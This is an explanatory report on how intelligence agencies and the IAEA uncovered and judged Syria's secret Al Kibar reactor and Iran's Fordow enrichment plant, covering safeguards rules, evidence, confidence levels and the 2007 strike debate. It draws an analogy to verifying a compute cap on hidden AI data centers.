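# Fordow and Al Kibar: two secret nuclear facilities found by intelligence, and what they teach about finding a hidden data center

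## What were Fordow and Al Kibar, and what were Iran and Syria obliged to declare?

Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor that Syria built in secret near the Euphrates, in the east of the country. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before any government had shown the public or international inspectors evidence of what the building was. Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built in secret inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, while Iran was still building it, and inspectors visited it a month later. Each country had a treaty with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that required it to declare facilities of this kind. In its reports, the IAEA calls Al Kibar "Dair Alzour", after the province.

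### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs material whose atoms split easily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's measure of the amount needed for one bomb, the "significant quantity", is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Fordow could have supplied the uranium and Al Kibar the plutonium.

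Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges at high speed, which concentrates the lighter isotope. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Iran designed Fordow to hold 16 cascades with a total of about 3,000 centrifuges.

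Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit is defined using the function V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the uranium-235 share. A plant that splits F kg of feed into P kg of product and T kg of waste performs P·V(product) + T·V(waste) − F·V(feed) units of work. If the waste still holds 0.3 percent uranium-235, enriching natural uranium to produce one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 5,400 SWU. The plant has done about two-thirds of that work by the time the uranium reaches 4 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and nearly all of it by 60 percent.

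A centrifuge hall is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same machines can make fuel or weapon material, depending on how the operator connects them and how often the product is fed back in. The hall's size is a better clue than its equipment. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), 3,000 centrifuges were too few to keep a power reactor fueled, but the United States estimated that they could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon a year.

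The plutonium route starts with a reactor. Graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor with a graphite core can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant. As the reactor runs, some neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The operator then removes the spent fuel, and a separate chemical plant dissolves it and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compares Al Kibar to North Korea's gas-cooled graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which produces 25 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so in 300 days it would make about 7 kg, a little under one significant quantity.

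Al Kibar never ran, and Syria could not have used it to make a weapon without reprocessing its fuel. Later evidence suggests that Syria planned to do so. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the IAEA linking one nearby location to "planned reprocessing activities". ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor's configuration "very efficient" for making material directly usable in weapons. He added that intentions cannot be judged.

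### What a safeguards agreement requires

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's entered into force in May 1974, and Syria's dates from February 1992. The agreement requires the state to declare its nuclear material and the facilities that hold or will hold it. The IAEA checks the state's accounts of this material against its inspectors' measurements, and uses cameras and seals to watch for diversion between visits.

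For each facility, the state must also hand over design information. This covers the plant's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, and the path nuclear material will take through it. Inspectors then visit and compare the building with the documents. With early drawings, the IAEA can plan where to put cameras and seals and make sure that nobody builds a hidden route for removing material. The IAEA's model agreement limits requests to the minimum the agency needs, and a state may have inspectors read especially sensitive documents on its own premises.

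These obligations also cover military sites. Syria told the IAEA that Al Kibar was a non-nuclear military installation, and that Syria therefore owed no further information. The IAEA replied that comprehensive safeguards agreements do not limit access to a place merely because it may be military, and offered to arrange visits that would protect Syrian secrets.

Routine inspections go to declared facilities, so the system is weak at places a state has not declared. The agreements also allow special inspections. If the IAEA considers the state's information and its own routine visits insufficient to do its job, it can request access to additional information or locations after consulting the state. The Board of Governors, the body of member states that rules on violations, can declare the request urgent and essential, and the state must then comply without delay. Inspectors still cannot force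 their way in. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that a state may add to its safeguards agreement, narrows this gap. It entitles the IAEA to more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more kinds of places, including some without declared nuclear material. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, from January 2016 until February 2021. Syria had no protocol in force when Israel struck. In both countries, then, the IAEA lacked these broader powers in the years just before the secret facility was revealed. The agency's standing position is that, without the protocol, it cannot give credible assurance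 that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities.

If a state breaks its agreement, the Board decides what to do. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) told the Board that "non-compliance" has no special definition and does not oblige it to take any particular action. France, Germany, Britain and the United States read the rules more strictly. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they called the step that should follow the Board's 2025 finding against Iran "mandatory", but acknowledged that the Board had put it off for more than a year. Syria's case also moved slowly. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011, reported it to the UN Security Council, and lifted the finding only in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

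### When a new facility must be declared

Article 42 of Iran's Safeguards Agreement requires Iran to provide design information for a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. That phrase leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed set of rules, sets the working deadline.

Under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, states normally had to submit design information no later than 180 days before the first nuclear material was due to arrive. A government could therefore excavate and equip a plant for years without telling the IAEA. Acton explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009) that this left the agency too little time to prepare. The IAEA Board revised the rule in 1992 to require preliminary design information as soon as a state decides to build or authorises building, whichever comes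 first, and fuller details as the design develops.

Under the revised text, a state commits a violation if it conceals a plant after deciding to build it. The old text does not make a half-built secret plant a violation in itself, since the state can always say it was going to give notice in time. Peter Crail, an analyst quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom* (2009), called this a possible loophole and noted that Iran had made similar claims in 2002, when its first secret facilities became public.

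Iran accepted the revised text in a letter of 26 February 2003, a few months after an exile group had drawn attention to its undeclared facilities. On 29 March 2007, five days after the Security Council adopted a new resolution against its nuclear programme, Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the revised text and would "revert" to the 1976 version. It gave as its reason that parliament had never ratified the change. The agency asked Iran the next day to reconsider. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) states that, under Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement, agreed Subsidiary Arrangements cannot be changed unilaterally, and that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them.

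Iran's own practice weakens the ratification argument. Acton points out that Iran's parliament never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to change them as its enrichment plant at Natanz grew. On 22 March 2007, a week before the letter, Iran accepted a new safeguards approach at Natanz that included unannounced inspections.

It is less clear what kind of violation this was. The IAEA's legal adviser considered Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it difficult to call it a breach of the Safeguards Agreement itself, because the agency had for some 22 years accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying Article 42. The law professor Dan Joyner went further and questioned whether Subsidiary Arrangements bind states at all, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). Acton treats them as binding contracts.

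Iran's defense over Fordow depended on when it had decided to build. Iran said it began the enrichment plant in the second half of 2007, after its letter, and planned to open it in 2011. If the old text applied, Iran notified the IAEA well before the deadline when it disclosed the plant on 21 September 2009. However, satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. If the governments were right, Iran had decided to build while it still accepted the revised text, and its later letter could not excuse its failure to report the plant. The agency did not need to settle the date, because the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) concluded that Iran had violated its reporting obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements even on Iran's own chronology. The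 Security Council had separately ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, so the legal case against building Fordow did not rest on Code 3.1 alone.

Iran applied the revised text again under the 2015 deal and stopped for a second time on 23 February 2021, which still affects inspections. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel's bombing campaign began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

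Unlike Iran, Syria disputed the facts and said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it under Articles 42 and 43 of its agreement and Code 3.1. Article 42 covers when design information is due and Article 43 what it must contain. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors gained access to the remaining evidence. In September 2026 the agency listed the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store as facilities Syria should have declared, as Murphy reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). It also verified about 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods.

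In Iran, by contrast, inspectors have not returned to Fordow or the other bombed sites since June 2025, and Western governments were still pressing for their return in November 2026, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

### The two cases by date

| Date | Al Kibar and Syria | Fordow and Iran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Commercial satellite images cover the building and its surroundings | | IAEA, May 2011 |
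| 2002–2004 | | First construction at the Fordow site | IAEA, Nov 2009 |
| Feb 2003 | | Iran accepts the revised Code 3.1 | IAEA, March 2009 |
| 2006 | | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol; construction at Fordow resumes | IAEA, June 2026; IAEA, Nov 2009 |
| 29 March 2007 | | Iran announces a return to the old Code 3.1 | IAEA, May 2007 |
| Sept–Oct 2007 | Israel destroys the reactor; Syria clears and levels the site | | IAEA, May 2011 |
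| June 2008 | Inspectors visit and take samples | | IAEA, May 2011 |
| 21 Sept 2009 | | Iran informs the IAEA of a new enrichment plant | IAEA, Nov 2009 |
| 25 Sept 2009 | | The United States, Britain and France expose Fordow | Iran Watch |
| 26–27 Oct 2009 | | Inspectors examine Fordow | IAEA, Nov 2009 |
| 2011 | The Board finds Syria in breach | | The Jerusalem Post |
| July 2015 | | Iran and six powers conclude a nuclear deal, in effect from January 2016 | Congressional Research Service |
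| May 2018 | | The United States announces its withdrawal from the deal | Congressional Research Service |
| Feb 2021 | | Iran again stops applying the revised Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol | IAEA, June 2026 |
| 2024 | Inspectors take new samples; Assad falls late in the year | | Associated Press; Murphy |
| June 2025 | | The Board finds Iran in breach; Israel and the United States bomb its nuclear sites, including Fordow | IAEA, June 2026 |
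| Feb 2026 | | The United States and Israel attack Iran again | IAEA, June 2026 |
| Sept 2026 | The IAEA confirms the reactor; the Board closes the case | | Murphy; The Jerusalem Post |
| Nov 2026 | | Inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites | Murphy |

### The link to AI

Some proposals for governing AI would have states agree on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. No such international cap is in force. Training the most capable systems takes very many specialised chips, usually housed in big data centers, so a cap would probably require states to declare those sites and open them to inspectors, much as they declare nuclear facilities to the IAEA. A state that wanted to exceed the cap would then have a reason to build an undeclared data center. States negotiating the cap would have to decide, as with Code 3.1, whether the duty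 to declare begins when a government approves the building or only shortly before the chips start running. A government that discovered an undeclared site would have to choose between exposing it and attacking it, as others did in 2007 and 2009.

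## How was Al Kibar discovered, and how certain was the intelligence?

American intelligence agencies suspected for several years that Syria and North Korea were working on something nuclear before they knew what it was. In early 2007, Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar, and by June the American agencies were confident that it was a reactor. They had much less evidence about what Syria meant to do with the plutonium the reactor would produce.

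### Contacts, coded messages and an unexplained building

Much of the public record on the American side comes from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a briefing that unnamed officials gave reporters on 24 April 2008. In 2001, US intelligence agencies began receiving information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. Analysts then reread older reports and estimated that the cooperation had begun around 1997. By 2003 they thought the dealings were probably nuclear, because of the people involved, but they did not know what the project was or where it was located. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building near the Euphrates.

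The images did not show what the building was for. In the only good ones, the exterior was already complete, and no cooling system, large power supply or heavy ventilation was visible. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, says in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* that from the air it looked like a Walmart. He recalls that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, found the site in 2004 and labelled it "enigmatic", though other accounts put the discovery a year or two later. Also in 2004, the National Security Agency intercepted messages from that part of the Syrian desert to North Korea, in a North Korean code that the CIA could not break.

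Israel began to suspect Syria later and with less conviction. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), which compares the published accounts, reports that analysts at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, suggested in February 2004 that Syria had a nuclear program. Libya's secret program had taken Israel by surprise shortly before. The Mossad's head, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. Military intelligence raised the suspicion again in 2006, and its chief, Amos Yadlin, took it to the prime minister, who told him to confirm or refute it. In *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (Shoval and Limor, 2018), Yadlin recalls that the Mossad's first operations "yielded nothing" and that many of his colleagues thought the search wasted resources that Israel needed for Iran. Israeli intelligence flagged several sites before it settled on the square building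 it later called "the cube".

Syria had organized the project to defeat eavesdroppers. According to Ynet, a general named Muhammad Suleiman ran it through a body separate from the rest of the armed forces, and his couriers carried sealed envelopes by motorcycle. Even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor. Syria also placed no air-defense missiles nearby, where they would have marked the site as important. In April 2008, President Bashar al-Assad defended himself by asking whether anyone would logically leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns, The Washington Times (2008) reported.

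### The photographs

Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, gives the fullest account of the breakthrough. In the first days of March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. While he was out, Mossad agents entered his residence there and copied material from his computer. They left in less than an hour with roughly three dozen color photographs taken inside the Al Kibar building. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, briefed Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. An Israeli intelligence report of 30 March stated without qualification that Syria had set up a reactor to produce plutonium. The army declassified the report in 2018, and Proto Thema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor* (2018)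 quotes it.

Other accounts differ on the details. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* cites Israeli and German press reports that the Mossad got into a Syrian official's laptop in London in 2006 and found hundreds of photographs. In 2008, American officials spoke only of "dozens" and refused to say who had taken or obtained them. Accounts also disagree about whether the discovery was luck. Oleson says the Mossad targeted Othman because military intelligence had asked for help with its suspicion, whereas Ynet's *Mossad and Syrian reactor* relays foreign reports that nobody in Israel knew of the reactor until the agents looked through his files. Yadlin's account of a search that began in 2006 contradicts those reports.

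Yadlin and his critics both have a stake in how the discovery is judged. According to Al-Monitor (2018), the former Mossad chief Tamir Pardo called the affair "a resounding intelligence fiasco" that only a small group of Mossad agents had rescued. Harel and Benn, in *No Longer a Secret*, report that several senior intelligence figures considered it Israel's worst intelligence failure since the surprise attack of 1973. Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018), in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, reply that it was a surprise but not a failure, since Israel found the reactor before it was running. The discovery did come in time, but by the American dating Syria had been building for about six years, and the reactor was within months of starting.

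Israel's defense minister, Amir Peretz, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the reactor on 18 April. Dagan took the photographs to Hayden, Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley. Elliott Abrams, then Hadley's deputy, writes in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that Dagan visited the White House in May. The Mossad knew little about North Korea's part in the project, and Dagan asked Hayden to combine the photographs with what the CIA had on North Korea.

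### What each piece of evidence could show

The interior photographs were the strongest evidence. They showed a steel-lined reinforced concrete vessel under construction, small pipes around the liner to carry cooling water, and an array of vertical tubes in the top for control rods and refueling. A gas-cooled graphite reactor needs all of these, and it is hard to think of another building that would.

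The photographs were useful only if they were genuine and had been taken at Al Kibar. Hayden did not know how the Mossad had obtained them, so he told his experts to look for signs of forgery. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture, Ynet reports, but judged the rest authentic. To confirm the location, analysts traced details from one picture to the next, from a crawlspace to a wall to a window with a protruding ventilation duct, and then found that window and duct in satellite images. They could not tell from this evidence whether Syria had fuel for the reactor or where it would take the plutonium.

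Al Kibar's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon helped analysts identify the Syrian reactor's type and estimate its capacity. The two had a similar pattern of tube openings, and according to the US officials, only North Korea had built such a reactor in the past 35 years. The resemblance is weaker evidence of who built Al Kibar. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that Yongbyon followed a British design, Calder Hall, which had been available for decades. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, also wondered in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) whether the CIA was underestimating how much Syria could have done by itself.

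Photographs from different stages of construction show that Syria added thin outer walls and a light roof after finishing the main reactor hall, which hid an outline much like Yongbyon's. The building also stood in a canyon, behind an earth mound that blocked the view from below. However, states conceal many kinds of military site, so the disguise did not show what the building contained. It was more useful for explaining why the satellite images had been so uninformative.

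The cooling pipes were more direct evidence of a reactor. They ran from the Euphrates up the canyon to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent the water through heat exchangers in the building, and a separate pipeline would have returned the heated water to the river. Officials argued that an oil-burning power station would have needed fuel storage and turbines, and that an irrigation or water-treatment plant would have had pipes leading away from the site, but they saw none of these. In a speech that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, Hayden claimed that once Syria laid the pipes in the spring of 2007, his analysts would soon have recognised the reactor even without the photographs. Nobody can test that claim, and the analysts would have had little time, because Syria finished the visible parts of the pipeline and pump house in early August, about a month before the Israeli attack.

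Completion of the pipes also limited what satellites could reveal about when the reactor would start. US officials saw no further outside work that Syria needed to do, so they had to assume it could start the reactor at any moment, although weeks or months of testing were likely. But Crail, in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, notes that the agencies had not found where Syria would get its uranium fuel rods, so the date of full operation remained unclear.

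The evidence that North Korea and Syria cooperated on nuclear work was good, but the evidence that North Koreans helped build the reactor was weaker. Senior staff from Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, and North Korean nuclear officials were in the reactor's region early and late in 2007. One photograph showed Othman beside Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon. It was undated, but a car behind the two men had Syrian license plates. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked whether any pictures showed North Koreans at the reactor itself, and the officials giving the briefing did not answer clearly. Makovsky writes that the Israeli photographs did show North Korean workers at the site.

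The procurement evidence was also indirect. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor. In 2006 a North Korean nuclear organisation reportedly took part in a cargo transfer "to probably al Kibar". The officials who briefed reporters on the transfer did not tell them whether they knew what the cargo was. Crail adds that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria.

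According to Makovsky, Israel also sent a special-operations unit to within a mile of the reactor in June 2007 to take pictures and soil samples. Oleson reports that the soldiers were discovered and came back without convincing evidence. If so, the case still rested mainly on what the Mossad had copied in March.

### Two earlier mistakes

American analysts had already misread a site with several of the same clues. In 1989, satellite photographs showed North Korea digging tunnels and laying pipelines at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, analysts grew more suspicious when they learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. Some judged from the amount of excavated soil that the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and thought its dams and pipelines were parts of a cooling system.

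Quinones, a former State Department officer for North Korea, doubted this. Before any inspection, he wrote in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put all kinds of facilities underground, and he urged the United States to demand a visit. North Korea at first said the site was used to store food and asked for $300 million for access, but it agreed to a visit in March 1999 and received large amounts of food aid.

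Fourteen Americans inspected the tunnels from 20 to 22 May. They chose their own route and measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex. The tunnels were mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999).

The empty tunnels did not quite settle what North Korea had planned. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), the department's spokesman said the work had not reached the stage at which such equipment would normally arrive. The layout was better evidence, since the US experts found the site unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. State Department's *State Department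 Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the site unchanged and still empty a year later.

Like Al Kibar, Kumchang-ri had water pipes, a remote location and a connection to Yongbyon. The main difference was that analysts could see inside the Al Kibar building in 2007. The similarity makes Hayden's claim that the pipes alone would have left "little doubt" less convincing.

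The second mistake was more recent and had far worse consequences. In 2002 the US agencies estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, and the United States invaded the next year. Hayden called the estimate "a clean swing and a miss" in Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), and blamed it on the agencies rather than on political pressure. When he briefed President George W. Bush and his advisers on Al Kibar in June 2007, he assumed they would all be thinking of Iraq. The secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said she wished she had had such intelligence officers a few years earlier.

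Yadlin and Siman-Tov agree that Iraq had made the CIA cautious, but they think geography also led Israel and the United States to interpret the same facts differently. Israel saw any reactor in a hostile neighboring country as an intolerable threat, while the United States could wait to see whether Syria built the other facilities it needed to make a bomb.

### Trying to prove it was something else

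According to Makovsky, Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." These aims conflicted, because the usual way to check a judgment is to show it to more people. The CIA responded by bringing in a few analysts who had not yet heard of Al Kibar. It also asked imagery specialists, and nuclear experts at the Department of Energy, to examine the photographs.

Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes two "red teams", outsiders whose job is to challenge a conclusion. The first was a single private-sector analyst with a security clearance, assigned to argue that the building was a reactor. The CIA gave him the interior and satellite pictures but didn't tell him where the site was. Within days he replied, "That's a North Korean reactor."

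The second team consisted of senior CIA weapons analysts, and Hayden told them to prove that the building was something else. Over about a week, they considered a chemical weapons plant, a missile or rocket facility and a vanity project of Assad's, but had particular trouble explaining the interior photographs. Their best alternative was a fake reactor, which Assad might have built because for some reason he wanted someone to bomb it.

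The second exercise was more informative because a capable team told to argue against a reactor failed to make the case. The first team's conclusion was weaker evidence, since an analyst told to argue for a reactor, with pictures of something very like one, will probably find one. But both teams worked largely from the same photographs, so neither could independently confirm that the photographs were reliable. That depended on the forgery check and on the match with satellite images, which the United States had collected itself.

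CIA analysts also compared the explanations formally by listing the evidence that did not fit each one. A conventional power plant and a water-treatment works both fit the evidence poorly. They took more seriously the idea that North Korea had built the reactor for its own use, to replace the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down. They concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea's motive was cash.

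### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons program

Hayden gave Bush four conclusions, each with a confidence level, the label US agencies use to say how well supported a judgment is.

| Conclusion | Confidence in 2007 | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite images | No inspection on the ground |
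| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | Visits, contacts and procurement | Few details before 2005 |
| North Korea helped build this reactor | Medium, rising after the attack | Likeness to Yongbyon, the 2006 cargo | Little direct evidence of North Korean work at the site |
| The reactor was part of a weapons program | Low | No other convincing use | No reprocessing plant or warhead work found |

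The last line caused most of the confusion. A reporter at the 2008 briefing thought it sounded as if the agencies doubted that Syria wanted a bomb. The officials insisted that they had no such doubt. They believed the reactor was for a weapons program and had told the president so. The label "low" described how much evidence they had for that belief. Hayden later made the same point in the Bangor Daily News, asking why else Syria would have taken such a risk.

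Analysts could identify the reactor from its parts, but to prove that it belonged to a weapons program they would have needed evidence of reprocessing or of work on a warhead. They found neither, so they inferred the reactor's purpose by ruling out others. The building had no power lines, so it could not be meant to supply electricity. The case for ruling out research was weaker. Officials said only that the reactor was less suitable for it than facilities Syria already had.

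Made-up numbers can show how both labels could be right. Suppose an analyst is 98 percent sure that the building is a reactor and, if it is, 90 percent sure that it is for weapons. The chance that it is a reactor for weapons is then 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 percent, which is still very likely. Dozens of matching photographs support the 98 percent figure, so one new report would hardly change it. But the 90 percent figure rests on the lack of a better explanation, and could fall sharply if someone found, say, credible plans for a Syrian research program. A confidence level is meant to indicate how easily new evidence could change an estimate, which a probability alone does not show.

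The wording still served its readers badly. On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger* called the CIA's performance "linguistic fumbling". The label had also affected the president's choice. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he had told Olmert he could not justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Hayden had said so, but the label he used gave Bush little political cover.

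Former officials later argued over whether the rating was deliberately low. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote in 2011 that the agencies had shaped the intelligence to discourage an American strike, which Hayden denied. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011), written by three officials who had taken part in the discussions, called Woodward's account "revisionist and misleading". A simpler explanation for the low rating is that the agencies had not found a reprocessing plant, and neither had Israel. The IAEA's 2026 findings support both the judgment that the building was a reactor and the less certain judgment about its purpose.

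### Doubts outside government

Independent analysts had far less evidence in the months after the attack. By October 2007, newspapers were reporting that Israel had hit a reactor modeled on Yongbyon, but the public had seen only satellite images. The IAEA examined such images that month but could not reach a conclusion, according to Crail.

Lewis (2007), in *Syria Tidbits*, explained why he was holding back from calling the site a reactor. He found it highly suspicious, but people had also been suspicious of Kumchang-ri and of Tarhuna, a tunnel complex in Libya that US officials had taken for a chemical weapons plant. He also noted that a secure facility five kilometers east of Al Kibar had a building of about the same size that nobody was calling a reactor. ABC News had reported that Israel had a source inside with detailed pictures, but Lewis pointed out that the same report described the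 reactor as a concrete cylinder, when the building was plainly a box. He wrote that "the only way to *know* is to get inside," and that he would rather have IAEA inspectors than an informant of unknown reliability.

Lewis changed his mind when the interior photographs came out in April 2008. "Well, finally, some evidence," he wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), and he now presumed that the building had been a reactor. Three days later, according to Arms Control Wonk's collection *The Box on the Euphrates*, he was comparing the new pictures with earlier estimates of the building's size and finding details he could not yet reconcile. On the Arms Control Wonk podcast (2018), he still thought the satellite photographs had not been enough, and said that the Israelis appeared to have made the same judgment.

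## Why did Israel destroy Al Kibar in secret instead of exposing it?

Israel's leaders believed that if they exposed Al Kibar, Syria would stall until it had fueled the reactor, and an attack could then spread radioactive material. They also believed that Bashar al-Assad was less likely to retaliate if nobody announced the attack. In July 2007, President Bush chose to expose the reactor by taking the case to the IAEA and the UN Security Council. Israel refused, and Bush kept Israel's secret while it prepared to bomb the site.

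### The options in Washington

In the spring of 2007, Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, had a small group of officials draw up the options. They worked under the deliberately dull name "Drafting Committee," and Makovsky reports that they could not take relevant papers out of the White House Situation Room.

One option was an American air strike. General Peter Pace, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bush it would not be much of a military challenge, according to Abrams, who took notes at the meetings. The group also considered sending commandos, who might have left Syria unsure whom to blame. But it was unclear whether they could carry enough explosives to destroy the building, and Syria might have captured some of them.

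Israel could also bomb the reactor while the United States stood aside. The diplomatic alternative was to present the evidence to the IAEA's Board of Governors and demand immediate inspections and a halt to construction. If Syria refused, the United States would go to the Security Council. If the Council did nothing, the United States could still use force.

Hayden, the CIA director, told Ynet that the intelligence agencies recommended a harsher version of this plan. The White House would publish the photographs and give Assad a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor and let inspectors confirm it. If he refused, the United States would bomb it at once. The plan's weakness was that Assad could use the time to take some of the 7,000 American citizens in Syria hostage.

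Bush heard the arguments on 17 June in the White House residence. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike, which he thought would show that the United States was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Abrams and colleagues point out that Bush had threatened North Korea with serious consequences in October 2006 if it passed on nuclear technology. North Korea had kept working on the reactor anyway. When Cheney finished, Bush asked whether anyone agreed. "Not a single hand went up around the room," Cheney wrote in his memoir, quoted in The Forward's *Cheney Urged Bush To Attack Syria, New Book Says*.

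Abrams kept his hand down because he wanted Israel to do the bombing. Israel had fought a disappointing war against Hezbollah in Lebanon the year before, and he thought Israel's enemies would see it as paralysed if the Americans had to act in its place.

Robert Gates, the defense secretary, opposed a strike by either the United States or Israel. In his memoir, *Duty*, he predicted that an open American attack would "cause a firestorm" and look like an attempt to distract from failure in Iraq, according to Antiwar.com's *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars* (2014). He also doubted that the available intelligence would convince a skeptical public. Gates wanted to warn Israel that an attack would threaten its relationship with the United States, Abrams writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gates and Netanyahu*.

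Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, also favored diplomacy. She feared a war with both Syria and Hezbollah, and Israel's performance in Lebanon had weakened her faith in its military judgment. She also wanted to protect talks with North Korea about its nuclear program and a Middle East peace conference planned for later that year. Abrams suspected that she wanted Israel to feel dependent on the United States, too, so that it would make concessions to the Palestinians.

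Hayden's agency summed up its aim as "No core, no war". As he explained in the Bangor Daily News, this meant that the reactor must never start and that whatever stopped it must not lead to a wider war. The aim did not rule out attacking the reactor, but his analysts thought a strike would lead to such a war. They expected Assad, who had withdrawn his troops from Lebanon in 2005 under international pressure, to fight rather than accept another humiliation.

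### Bush's decision and Olmert's answer

Hayden recalls that Bush concluded from his briefing that the reactor was "not imminent danger", so the United States would not attack it. In his memoir, Bush adds that he expected the agencies' "low confidence" in a weapons program to leak, and that critics would then have accused him of starting another war on weak evidence. Abrams accepts this as a reason for the United States not to bomb the reactor, but says it does not explain why Bush also urged Israel not to.

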